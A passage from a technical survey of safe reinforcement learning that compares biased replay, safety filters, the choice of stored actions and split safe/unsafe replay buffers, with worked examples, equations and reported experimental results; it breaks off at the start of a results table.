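After initial exploration, each iteration of Szlak and Shamir's algorithm is a replay step with probability v and a real step otherwise. In a replay step, it draws a stored transition with probability w_t(s, a, s′, r) and updates the table with it. In a real step, the agent acts in the environment, updates the table with the result and stores the new transition. The algorithm then recalculates the replay probabilities from everything recorded so far.

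Their convergence theorem states that if the replay probabilities w_t approach fixed values w, the table converges with probability 1. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The agent must also keep trying every action in each state that it visits infinitely often, while favoring the best action more and more. The table then converges to the optimal values of an altered decision process, in which real and replayed outcomes mix:

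$$\tilde p(s',r\mid s,a)=\frac{(1-v)\,\rho(s,a)\,q(s',r\mid s,a)+v\,w(s,a,s',r)}{(1-v)\,\rho(s,a)+v\sum_{\bar s,\bar r}w(s,a,\bar s,\bar r)}.$$

Here q is the true probability of the next state and reward, and ρ(s, a) is the share of real steps in which the agent takes action a in state s. Szlak and Shamir's formula has no ρ because their proof sets the chance of visiting the pair to 1. Including ρ gives the replayed outcomes more weight, and the convergence argument then also requires ρ to converge. Once the agent avoids an action, ρ for that action approaches zero, so replay determines almost all of its estimated value.

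Ordinary replay does not have this effect in the long run. Szlak and Shamir's *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) proves that when the algorithm samples stored transitions uniformly, the Q-table converges to the optimal values, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair often enough. Very heavy replay can slow convergence, since new experience has to correct the difference between the buffer's averages and the true ones.

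For safety, Szlak and Shamir choose w in two stages. The chance of replaying a state-action pair is proportional to the variance of its immediate reward. Each distinct reward r recorded for that pair then gets a weight proportional to e^(−βr), regardless of how often it occurred, so a single very low reward can dominate. With β = 5, the value in their experiments, a reward lower by 1 gets 148 times the weight.

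The detour's reward never varies for the two-route robot, so this scheme replays only the shortcut, and almost every replay is of the violation. With v = 0.5, Szlak and Shamir's formula gives the shortcut an apparent violation rate of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The table compares the resulting values with those after deletion, and the detour is worth 5 throughout.

| Penalty per violation | True value of the shortcut | Value after deleting violations | Value after replaying the worst outcome |
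|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 7 | 10 | −6.5 |
| 100 | −1 | 10 | −50.5 |

In every case, the robot takes the shortcut under deletion and the detour under biased replay. Biased replay also distorts the policy, since the shortcut has the higher expected reward in the first two rows, but the distortion is toward caution. Biased replay is also not directly tied to a cost budget. The best policy under a budget of 0.05 takes the shortcut half the time, and no part of the scheme is designed to reach that rate.

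Szlak and Shamir's second theorem describes when the agent changes its mind. It applies to an action a whose reward accounts for nearly all the variance in the task. In a task with a single decision, the agent switches from a to another action b if

$$Q(a)-Q(b)<v\,\big(R(a)-r_{\min}\big),$$

where Q gives the values without replay, R(a) is the expected reward and r_min is the worst reward. Without a penalty, the robot's shortcut leads by 9 − 5 = 4, and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the robot switches. With v = 0.4, the right-hand side would be only 3.6 and it would keep taking the shortcut.

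Biased replay was tested against ordinary Q-learning in two small grid worlds, with 50,000 training episodes and v = 0.5. In the first, some moves on the shortest path to the goal gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. The Q-learning agent took this path, while the agent with biased replay went around the risky squares. In the second, the agent walked beside a cliff, and each move had a 10% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. The reward was −12 for falling, −1 for an ordinary step and 10 for reaching the goal. The Q-learning agent walked along the edge, while the agent with biased replay took a route farther away.

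Of two earlier risk-averse methods, one gave more weight to disappointing results when updating the table and worked only in the first grid. The other optimized the worst possible trajectory and worked only beside the cliff. These tests show that biased replay can change a policy in the intended direction, but both grids have at most 24 squares, and the comparison uses the learned routes, without counting accidents. Biased replay also requires the agent to experience a bad outcome before replaying it.

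### Actions missing from the data

A filter on states and actions can remove the shortcut completely, which prevents the critic from learning a false success rate, but the critic may still assign the missing action a high value. Fujimoto and colleagues show that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the optimal values of a decision process whose transition probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and in which a missing action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial table entry. The robot therefore takes the detour if the shortcut's entry starts at 0, but takes the shortcut if the entry starts at 8.

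A neural network has no separate entry for each action, so its estimate for an action missing from the data depends on how it generalizes from others. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum in the update selects those that are too high and passes their error back to earlier states. Suppose ten missing actions are all worth 0, and the critic independently overestimates or underestimates each by 1 with equal probability. The highest estimate is 1 unless all ten are too low, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The maximum therefore averages 0.998, even though the error of a single estimate averages zero.

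More data of the same kind may not help. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) reports that enlarging a fixed dataset did not fix the problem, since training never directly reduces the error on actions outside the dataset. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that recorded actions in several benchmark datasets had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum, but the actions that the critic rated highest were almost always at the edge of the permitted range. For a robot, such an action can mean maximum force, so overvaluing it may lead directly to dangerous behavior.

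Good training data can make this failure more likely. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, an actor-critic method, on a million transitions from an expert at a simulated hopping task. The agent soon began taking actions the expert had not, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Imitating the expert directly worked best on the same data. The data had enough examples of good behavior to copy, but too few of the alternatives for the critic to learn that they were worse.

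New experience corrects such errors only if the disappointing results stay in the buffer. If the overvalued action causes an accident, a filter that deletes violations also deletes the evidence that would lower the action's estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues avoid overvaluing missing actions by taking the maximum only over recorded ones. This cannot help the robot with 450 successful shortcuts and no failures in its buffer, because the shortcut is a recorded action with an average reward of 10.

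## Blocking unsafe actions before they enter the record

A safety filter checks each action before the agent executes it. If the check is sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe action, every executed transition is compliant. Deleting a violation from the buffer, by contrast, does not undo it, and the remaining records can make the action that caused it look safe.

### From the proposed action to the executed one

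At each step the policy proposes an action a, and the filter checks whether a belongs to the set of approved actions, A_ok(s). If it does, the agent executes it unchanged. Krasowski and colleagues divide filters into three types by how they handle the remaining actions. Action replacement executes some other approved action, which may be random or come from a backup controller. Action projection executes the approved action closest to the proposal:

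$$F(s,a)=\arg\min_{\hat a\in A_{\text{ok}}(s)}\lVert \hat a-a\rVert .$$

Action masking restricts the policy in advance, so that it can propose only approved actions.

Suppose the car is 41 m from the wall at 20 m/s, can brake at any rate from 0 to 5 m/s², and sets a new rate every tenth of a second. If it holds its speed, it will be 39 m away at the next step and need 40 m to stop. The filter rejects this action and approves only braking at about 2.5 m/s² or more. A backup controller might brake at 5, random replacement would draw a value between 2.5 and 5, and projection would brake at 2.5.

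The smallest correction can restrict later choices. After braking at 2.5, the car has only just enough room to stop, so the filter must impose full braking after that. If the car brakes at 5 instead, it has a metre to spare at the next step and can again choose from a range of braking rates. In their experiments with projection, Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row left very few approved actions. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the approved set.

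Masking is simple when there are few actions. The filter sets the probability of each rejected action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in A_{\text{ok}}(s)}\pi(b\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\in A_{\text{ok}}(s).$$

If the policy would hold its speed with probability 0.7, brake at 3 with probability 0.2 and brake at 5 with probability 0.1, masking changes these probabilities to 0, 2/3 and 1/3. In Q-learning, the maximum over next actions must also exclude the rejected ones. Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole action range to fit the approved one, but their method works only if both ranges are boxes with the same center. The car's approved range is the upper half of the full range, so a box inside it that shared the full range's center would contain little more than the value 2.5.

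A sound check needs a model that covers everything the system might do, observations with a known maximum error, and a starting state with at least one approved action. For example, if a wet road reduces a car's maximum braking from 5 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 40 m to 50 m. A check that assumes 40 m would approve unsafe actions on a wet road. Always assuming 50 m keeps the check sound in both conditions but makes the car brake 10 m earlier than necessary on a dry road.

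With a sound filter, the driver who used to brake at 30 m holds 20 m/s until the car is 40 m from the wall, and then the filter brakes. The episode has 70 transitions and no violation, instead of 55 transitions that end in a crash. Every state in it has an approved action, as the proof by induction requires. However, these records contain no crashes for a safety critic to learn from.

A sound filter enforces a state-wise constraint and not a cost budget, so it would never let the two-route robot take the shortcut.

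### Which action to store

After an intervention, the executed action differs from the one the agent proposed. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record this. The table applies them to the car at 41 m, when the policy proposes holding its speed and projection changes the action to braking at 2.5. In the table, r is the reward for the executed action and p is a penalty.

| What the buffer stores | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
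|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Hold speed | r |
| Proposed action with penalty | Hold speed | r − p |
| Executed action | Brake at 2.5 | r |
| Both | One record of each action | r − p for holding speed, r for braking |

The next state is the same in every record: the car is 39 m from the wall and has slowed to 19.75 m/s.

If the buffer stores the proposed action, the critic learns that holding speed at 41 m slows the car down. This is true only while the filter is active, so the policy may be unsafe without it. Every proposal between 0 and 2.5 also leads to the same braking and the same return, a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. An accurate critic is flat across that range, so a policy that improves by following the critic's slope gets no signal to change its proposal.

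A penalty can restore the slope. Markgraf and colleagues subtract w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, so the penalty is 6.25w for holding speed but only 0.25w for braking at 2. Training then favors safer proposals, but the penalty also changes the objective, and a large w may keep the agent further from the limit than safety requires.

A record of the executed action correctly describes what the car does, with or without a filter. But if the buffer stores only that action, it has no record of the rejected one, and a neural network may overvalue actions missing from its data. Storing both fills this gap by adding the rejected action with a penalty.

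The executed action suits off-policy learners better, because on-policy methods such as PPO assume that their current policy chose the recorded actions. The basic on-policy update averages

$$A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

over those actions, where θ stands for the policy's parameters and the advantage A(s, a) measures how much better the outcome was than the critic expected.

Suppose the policy holds its speed with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, and let its only parameter θ be the log-odds of braking. The derivative of log π is then 0.9 for braking and −0.1 for holding speed. Its average over the policy's own choices is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0, so a constant error in the critic's value estimate cancels. If the filter replaces every proposed action with braking and the buffer stores the executed action, the average is 0.9 and the error no longer cancels.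 A critic whose estimate is too high would make every advantage negative, and the update would make braking less likely even though the car braked every time.

Replay adds a reason to record executed actions rather than proposed ones. A transition recorded with the proposed action reflects both the environment and the filter in use at the time, so it becomes outdated when the filter changes. *FAITH* avoids this problem by training the task policy with PPO on new rollouts and keeping the filter fixed during each policy update. Its safety critic and filter learn off-policy from a replay buffer.

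Another approach is to treat the filter as the policy's last layer, so that the critic evaluates executed actions and the policy's gradient passes through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this gives the same optimal values as treating the filter as part of the environment. However, aliasing now affects the gradient directly. Changing the proposed action in the direction that the projection corrects doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. When the filter is part of the environment, errors in the critic can leave a nonzero gradient there.

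The comparison covered four simulated control tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. With TD3, an off-policy method whose policy has no randomness, treating the filter as part of the environment often worked better, and several runs of the other version failed to converge. Additional loss terms fixed this. On every task, the better of the two corrected versions matched or outperformed the environment version with penalties, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. With A2C, an on-policy method, both approaches make identical updates.

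### The first benchmark of the three types

Krasowski and colleagues published the first experimental comparison of replacement, projection and masking in 2022 and revised it in 2023. The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to stabilize a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They trained five algorithms ten times each: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and the off-policy methods TD3, SAC and DQN. All the filters used the same set of safe states, which they had computed from the system's equations.

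The filters prevented every violation. Without a filter, the agents trained with continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had average violation rates of 94% to 96% when tested on the quadrotor. The next table gives the share of steps in which the filter changed the action during the same tests. "Replacement" means substituting a random approved action.

| Algorithm | Filter | Stored proposed action | Stored proposed action with penalty | Stored executed action |
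|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | Replacement | 23% | 10% | 86% |
| PPO, continuous | Projection | 47% | 44% | 68% |
| PPO, discrete | Replacement | 2% | 0% | 82% |
| PPO, discrete | Projection | 46% | 2% | 74% |
| TD3 | Replacement | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| TD3 | Projection | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| SAC | Replacement | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| SAC | Projection | 52% | 49% | 49% |

Storing the executed action made PPO depend on the filter for most steps but had little effect on TD3 and SAC. This difference might be expected because PPO learns on-policy and the other two learn off-policy. For SAC, the type of filter mattered more than which action the buffer stored. Projection intervened in about half of SAC's steps in either case, compared with 5% for replacement.

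Replacement also earned the highest average reward across the five algorithms, and adding a penalty gave the best results overall. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommended using a penalty where possible and using the executed action only with off-policy methods. They advised against projection unless a designer already has a suitable set of constraints, because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization without a solution. They found masking easy to use with discrete actions.

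These recommendations are based on two stabilization tasks, one with two state variables and one with six. Markgraf and colleagues later found that penalties helped less consistently. Larger penalties sometimes made TD3 much worse at balancing a pendulum, and penalties slightly reduced A2C's performance in a navigation task where the best path ran close to obstacles.

### Why a perfect filter need not reduce performance

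A filter restricts what an agent can try, so it might also limit how well the agent can perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter has no such cost in the long run. Let Ω* be the set of all feasible states, and let A_safe(s) contain the actions that are certain to keep the agent in Ω*. A perfect filter satisfies

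$$F(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{for every } a,\qquad F(s,a)=a\ \text{for every } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves safe ones unchanged, which makes it the most permissive filter that is still sound. It can replace an unsafe action with any safe one.

The filter and the environment together form a new Markov decision process, the filtered process:

$$p_F(s'\mid s,a)=p(s'\mid s,F(s,a)),\qquad r_F(s,a)=r(s,F(s,a)).$$

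In this process, the agent can propose any action and needs no information about the filter. Accordingly, a diagram in the conference version of Oh and colleagues' paper shows a buffer that stores the proposed action.

The theorem has three parts. First, the agent stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever actions it proposes. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on the filtered one. Third, if a policy's value is within ε of the optimum in the filtered process, running it with the same filter gives a value within ε of that of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

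The last part follows from the equation for the optimal value in the filtered process:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,F(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,F(s,a))}[V(s')]\Big\}.$$

F(s, a) is always a safe action, and it can be any safe action because the filter leaves those unchanged. The maximum over all actions a is therefore the same as a maximum over A_safe(s), which gives the equation for the best safe policy. Since γ is less than 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

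The proof assumes that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, that a perfect filter exists, and that neither the filter nor the environment changes over time. The algorithm's usual convergence conditions, such as enough exploration, must also hold in the filtered process. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not guarantee that a method without a convergence proof will find the optimum. Action aliasing can therefore slow or stop learning even with a perfect filter.

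"No loss" here means no loss compared with the best policy with zero violations. Oh and colleagues describe their problem as a constrained Markov decision process with a budget of exactly zero. For the two-route robot, the theorem guarantees a reward of 5 rather than the 7 available under a budget of 0.05.

A sound filter that is too strict can lower performance further. The same proof works with A_ok(s) in place of A_safe(s), as long as the filter leaves approved actions unchanged and at least one approved action is always available. The agent can then learn the best policy that uses only approved actions. If the check assumes a wet road, this policy makes the car brake at 50 m even on a dry one. The theorem does not quantify the reward lost to this caution.

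### Experiments with learned filters

Oh and colleagues could not build a perfect filter for their experiments. They report that the standard calculation of Ω* is impractical beyond six continuous state dimensions, and their agents observed 40 or 72 numbers. They instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a function that estimates whether a state is safe, then built two filters from these.

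The value-based filter compares the learned estimate with a threshold and switches to the fallback policy if the proposed action seems unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It approves the action if the simulated vehicle nearly stops without a violation, because a stationary vehicle remains safe in these tasks.

Both tasks used a small two-wheeled car and came from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. The researchers trained SAC with each filter and compared it with CPO and with unfiltered SAC, for which a violation ended the episode. Each method had five runs of 100,000 steps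 in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. CPO had the most violations in Goal and unfiltered SAC had the most in Circle.

In Goal, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as unfiltered SAC, while CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only after longer training. In Circle, SAC with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most. CPO earned little within the training limit but reached about the level of unfiltered SAC with more training.

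These results support the theorem's safety claim more strongly than its performance claim. The rollout-based filter is sound if its simulation matches the environment, which is enough to explain why there were no violations. But it is not the most permissive filter, because it rejects an action whenever the fallback policy fails to stop the car within 100 steps, even if another policy could have kept the car safe. The fallback policy learned to slow down near obstacles, or to turn on the spot until they were out of sight, without being trained to stop. The value-based filter is neither sound nor the most permissive, so no part of the theorem strictly applies to it.

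The high rewards are encouraging, but they do not measure how close the learned policies are to the best safe policy, whose reward is unknown in these tasks. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped in Circle by removing unproductive attempts near the wall, but the theorem does not cover learning speed. In Goal, the shortest path often avoided the obstacles anyway, so an overly strict filter would have had little effect on the reward. A task whose best route runs close to the safety limit would test the performance claim better.

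The comparison also leaves out the training and tuning needed to make the filters. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as each agent had in Goal, and the violation counts cover only the later training. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of reward and safety. However, one filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, which spreads this work across them. CPO also used smaller networks than SAC, with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256.

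Later systems also approximate the perfect filter. A proof in *FAITH* assumes a perfect filter, but the system learns its filter from data. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter that searches the actions its safety critic accepts for the one closest to the main policy's proposal, and uses a fallback policy if the search fails. The main policy trains and acts with the same filter, so it can learn to avoid unnecessary interventions.

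The safety of such systems depends on how often the learned filter approves an unsafe action. If one step in 10,000 led to a violation this way, 100,000 steps of training would produce about ten violations. The rate could rise during training, because if some wrongly approved actions earn high rewards, the policy will learn to propose them more often.

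## Keeping safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers

A sound safety filter leaves a safety critic with no accidents to learn from. Even without a filter, accidents become a smaller part of the replay buffer as the agent improves, and new records eventually overwrite old ones. Many systems therefore keep unsafe experience in a separate buffer. Safe records then cannot displace unsafe ones, and the designer can choose how often each kind appears in training.

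### Routing and sampling

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Label each transition as safe or unsafe.
2. Store the transition in the safe or the unsafe buffer, according to its label.
3. For every training batch of B items, draw qB at random from the unsafe buffer and the other (1 − q)B from the safe one.

If violations make up 0.5% of experience and a batch has 256 items, uniform sampling from a single buffer gives 1.28 violations per batch on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. With separate buffers and q = 0.25, every batch contains exactly 64 violations.

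Designers choose very different shares. Ju and colleagues use q = 0.8 for their walking robots. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) varies the share instead. A teacher takes over from the agent in risky states, and the teacher and agent have separate buffers. The teacher's share of each batch follows its intervention rate, so the share falls as interventions become rarer. This avoids overemphasizing risky states, but the agent also practises less on them late in training.

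Drawing a fixed share of each batch from the unsafe buffer reuses its records heavily when that buffer is small. If the buffers hold 5,000 unsafe and 995,000 safe records, then over a million batches each unsafe record appears about 12,800 times and each safe record about 193 times. A network may memorize the 5,000 unsafe records instead of learning what they have in common.

Outdated labels also last longer. If earlier drivers crashed after passing the 60 m mark at full speed, a 40-step horizon label puts that state in the unsafe buffer. It stays there after the policy has learned to brake at 60 m, and a critic that keeps training on it may continue to rate the state as dangerous.

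### How the share changes predicted probabilities

Oversampling violations makes them look more likely than they are. Let p be the share of violations in the stored experience and q their share of each batch. If P(s, a) is the probability of a violation in the stored experience, a critic that fits the batches exactly learns a different probability, P̂(s, a). By Bayes' rule, the two are related by

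$$\frac{\hat P(s,a)}{1-\hat P(s,a)}=\frac{P(s,a)}{1-P(s,a)}\times\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

The last factor multiplies the odds of a violation by the same amount for every state and action. With p = 0.005, the factor is 66.3 for q = 0.25 and 199 for q = 0.5.

| True probability of a violation | Prediction with q = 0.25 | Prediction with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 16.6% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 50% |
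| 1% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 88% | 96% |

Oversampling violations keeps the actions in the same order from safest to riskiest, so a filter that only rejects the riskiest actions can still work with a higher threshold. A cost budget, however, needs the actual probabilities. In the thousand records of the two-route robot, 5% are violations. Increasing their share to 25% of each batch raises the predicted violation rate of the shortcut from 10% to 41%. Under a budget of 0.05, the robot would then take the shortcut 12% of the time instead of 50%, and its expected reward would fall from 7 to about 5.5.

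Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each item in the training loss:

$$w_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{p}{q},\qquad w_{\text{safe}}=\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

In the batch of 256, each violation gets a weight of 0.02 and each safe transition a weight of about 1.327. The 64 violations together count as 1.28 items and the 192 safe transitions as 254.72, which are their average counts under uniform sampling. The critic therefore learns the true probabilities again. It still benefits from the separate buffers, because each update averages over 64 different violations instead of none, one or two.

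A designer can also leave the training unchanged and divide the predicted odds by 66.3 afterwards. Both corrections depend on the current value of p, which changes as the policy improves. If violations fell to 0.05% of the stored experience, the factor would rise to 666. Szlak and Shamir deliberately omit the correction because the distortion makes their agent cautious.

### Which component learns from which buffer

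A safety critic needs both buffers because it would learn to rate every action as dangerous if it trained only on unsafe records, and every action as safe if it trained only on safe ones. Training only on data from cautious behavior causes a related problem, which *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) illustrates with a robot that handles a bag. The buffer contains only the actions of a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The critic therefore has little data on the actions it must evaluate when the robot is working, such as dragging the bag along a table.

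The reward critic also needs the unsafe records, since it overvalues the robot's shortcut without them.

The policy is the component that designers can train on the safe buffer alone. This makes most sense if the policy imitates stored actions. An actor-critic policy does not copy stored actions, so it can also train on the unsafe buffer, which contains the states where it most needs to practise recovering.

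### One buffer for safety and none for the task

*FAITH*, a humanoid-robot system from October 2026, separates experience by which component learns from it, not by whether it is safe. The safety critic, a backup policy and the safety filter all train on one replay buffer that holds both safe and unsafe transitions. The task policy trains with PPO on the task reward alone and never uses this buffer. The buffer is large so that the safety components can still learn from old violations and near misses as the task policy changes.

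The safety critic estimates peak harm, the worst value of the harm function h that will occur after an action if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. It satisfies

$$Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\},$$

where s′ is the next state. The backup policy learns to choose the action a′ with the least predicted harm. For example, suppose that the car must stop before a line instead of a wall, and that h is its distance past the line in metres, with negative values before it. At 20 m/s, full braking has a peak harm of −20 from 60 m away and 10 from 30 m away.

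FAITH assumes a deterministic environment, so each action has one correct value. Drawing a record more often may help the network fit that value, but it does not change the value. A split buffer would therefore not need the correction that a critic that estimates violation probabilities needs.

The filter F is a neural network that changes the proposed action a. Its training loss is

$$\lVert F(s,a)-a\rVert^2+\lambda\max\{0,\ Q_h(s,F(s,a))+\delta\},$$

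where δ is a safety margin and λ grows during training. The first term keeps the change small and the second penalizes predicted harm. If no action is safe, the second term still favors the least harmful one.

The filtered task policy may rarely choose the backup policy's actions, so the critic could be wrong about them. FAITH therefore lets the backup policy act for part of some trajectories and stores the results in the buffer but excludes these trajectories from the PPO update.

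An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system, tested this step by replacing the backup trajectories with ordinary filtered ones. In a simple task where a point accelerates along a line, the average safety rate from feasible starts fell from 100% to 84%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With three training runs, this is consistent with two runs near 100% and one near 52%. In a simulated driving task, the rate fell from 100% to 98%. The backup trajectories seem to prevent an occasional serious failure. But the experiment changes what enters the buffer, so it does not show whether keeping old violations helps or whether a split buffer would work better.

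In the main humanoid test, a robot with 29 joints had to walk without any part of its body entering protected areas, which represented people. FAITH prevented violations in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated episodes and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in only 80% of episodes. A filter based on a simplified model of the robot's motion could match FAITH's safety rate but then kept at most 90% of the return.

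The advantage was smaller when each episode began with a push. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 84.5% for the best simpler filter. Its return was lower, at 80 compared with 116, partly because it learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. Tests on a real robot showed the same behavior but produced no safety statistics.

### Why agents repeat old catastrophes

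Keeping records of dangerous experience in a separate buffer dates back at least to *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016). The paper studies DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table of values with a neural network. A DQN agent can learn to avoid a catastrophe and later return to it. Once the agent behaves safely, new records replace the catastrophes in its buffer. The network then has no training data to keep its value estimates for the dangerous actions low, and those estimates can drift until the agent prefers those actions again.

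A larger penalty does not solve this, because the penalty is stored in the records and leaves the buffer with them. Keeping every record only delays the problem, since the share of catastrophes in a uniform sample still shrinks toward zero. A lookup table of action values avoids this problem because updating other entries does not change the entry for a dangerous action.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01 per step, plus random noise, and earns more reward higher up. A player who goes past the top falls off, which ends the episode. A good policy climbs but turns back before the edge. The DQN agent quickly learned such a policy, but with further training it switched to always moving right.

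Their solution adds a fear model, a network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. After each catastrophe, the k preceding states go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The fear model takes half of each batch from each buffer. The DQN still trains on an ordinary replay buffer, but its target now includes a penalty:

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

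F(s′) is the predicted probability of a catastrophe, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The danger buffer affects the policy only through F, which can keep discouraging a dangerous action after the DQN's own buffer no longer contains any examples of it.

A theorem limits how much reward can be lost to this penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, an optimal policy for the penalized task loses at most λε in average reward. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.005 for λ = 0.5, the value used in the Atari experiments, but 0.4 for λ = 40, used in Adventure Seeker. The guarantee is therefore weak for large penalties unless the best policy almost never enters danger states.

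The algorithm does not correct for filling half of each batch with danger states. If danger states make up 0.5% of the stored experience, a state with a true risk of 1% gets a predicted risk of 67%, so the penalty is 0.67λ instead of 0.01λ. This may help the agent stay away from danger, but it makes λ hard to interpret.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. The fear model also greatly improved results in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, although k had to be 20 there. With k = 5, the warning sometimes came too late to save the pole. The results in three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, were less uniform:

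| Game | Reward with fear model | Catastrophes with fear model |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher than DQN | Similar to DQN |
| Asteroids | Higher than DQN | Fewer than DQN |
| Freeway | Rose quickly, while DQN stayed at zero | Not the main difference |

Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophes more often when training a DQN without a fear model, and found no improvement. They conclude that the agent needs a warning zone around the catastrophe. No experiment trained the fear model on a single mixed buffer, so the results do not isolate the effect of splitting the buffer.

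### Does splitting the buffer help?

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used a split buffer for all of the agent's learning. The system, MBHI, learns a model of the environment and a "Blocker" that imitates a human's judgment of which states are catastrophic. Before acting, the agent simulates up to ten steps of its current policy. If the Blocker predicts a catastrophe, a planner chooses another action. Each batch of 512 transitions is drawn equally from the safe and unsafe buffers, and importance sampling corrects for this ratio.

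Someone still has to supply the unsafe examples. Xu and colleagues report three to five hours of human oversight per task, at about a tenth of a second per label. To collect catastrophes faster during this phase, they sometimes started the agent near the obstacle and hid the penalty for collisions, so that the agent would not learn to avoid the obstacle too soon.

Across five simulated control tasks, MBHI had far fewer catastrophes than STEVE, the learning algorithm it builds on, and almost none in the simplest tasks. STEVE kept having catastrophes even after its performance levelled off, which is consistent with forgetting. Xu and colleagues also added the split buffer to HIRL, an earlier human-oversight method, and tested the combination. It often failed to prevent catastrophes that required several steps of warning, but still had significantly fewer than STEVE. They attribute this difference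 to the buffer, but HIRL also blocks actions and penalizes the agent for proposing them, which STEVE does not, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of learning without replay, with one shared buffer, and with two separate buffers, using a grid world with three rooms. The agent learns separate values for rewards and punishments, and the policies based on these values influence each other during training. Separate buffers consistently gave faster learning, shorter routes and fewer collisions. The benefit was greatest when the two policies influenced each other strongly, because agents with one buffer or none then often went back to risky shortcuts.

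This experiment does isolate the effect of splitting the buffer, and it suggests a mechanism. Separate buffers hardly changed the learned reward values but produced a clearer map of punishment around the obstacles. The evidence is still indirect for splitting by safety label, because Wang and Uchibe assign each transition to a buffer by comparing how likely the goal-seeking policy and a punishment-seeking policy were to choose the action. A collision can therefore end up in either buffer. Their later robot simulations do not test the split again, because all the reward-punishment methods in them used separate buffers.

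### Storing successful recoveries

A separate buffer can also store actions that took the agent out of danger. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) uses a cost between 0 and 1 that rises as the agent approaches a failure. A state is dangerous if its cost is at least 0.5. When an action takes the agent from a dangerous state to one with a cost below 0.5, the system stores the action, its reward and a short description of the state.

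The system groups similar states into clusters, with about √N clusters for N stored actions (20 clusters for 400 actions, for example). When the agent is in danger again, the system finds the cluster that matches its current state. If the policy's proposed action is in that cluster, the agent executes it. Otherwise it executes the stored action with the highest reward.

This buffer suits on-policy methods, which normally discard their data after each update. But it records only successes, so an action that worked once by luck looks the same as one that always works. An unreliable action with a high reward could take priority over a reliable one.

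Hsu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. The table gives total failures during training, scaled so that 1 is the worst result of any tested method on that task. TRPO is an on-policy method that limits the size of each policy update, and PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for costs to PPO.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with recovery buffer | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian with recovery buffer | Intrinsic fear |
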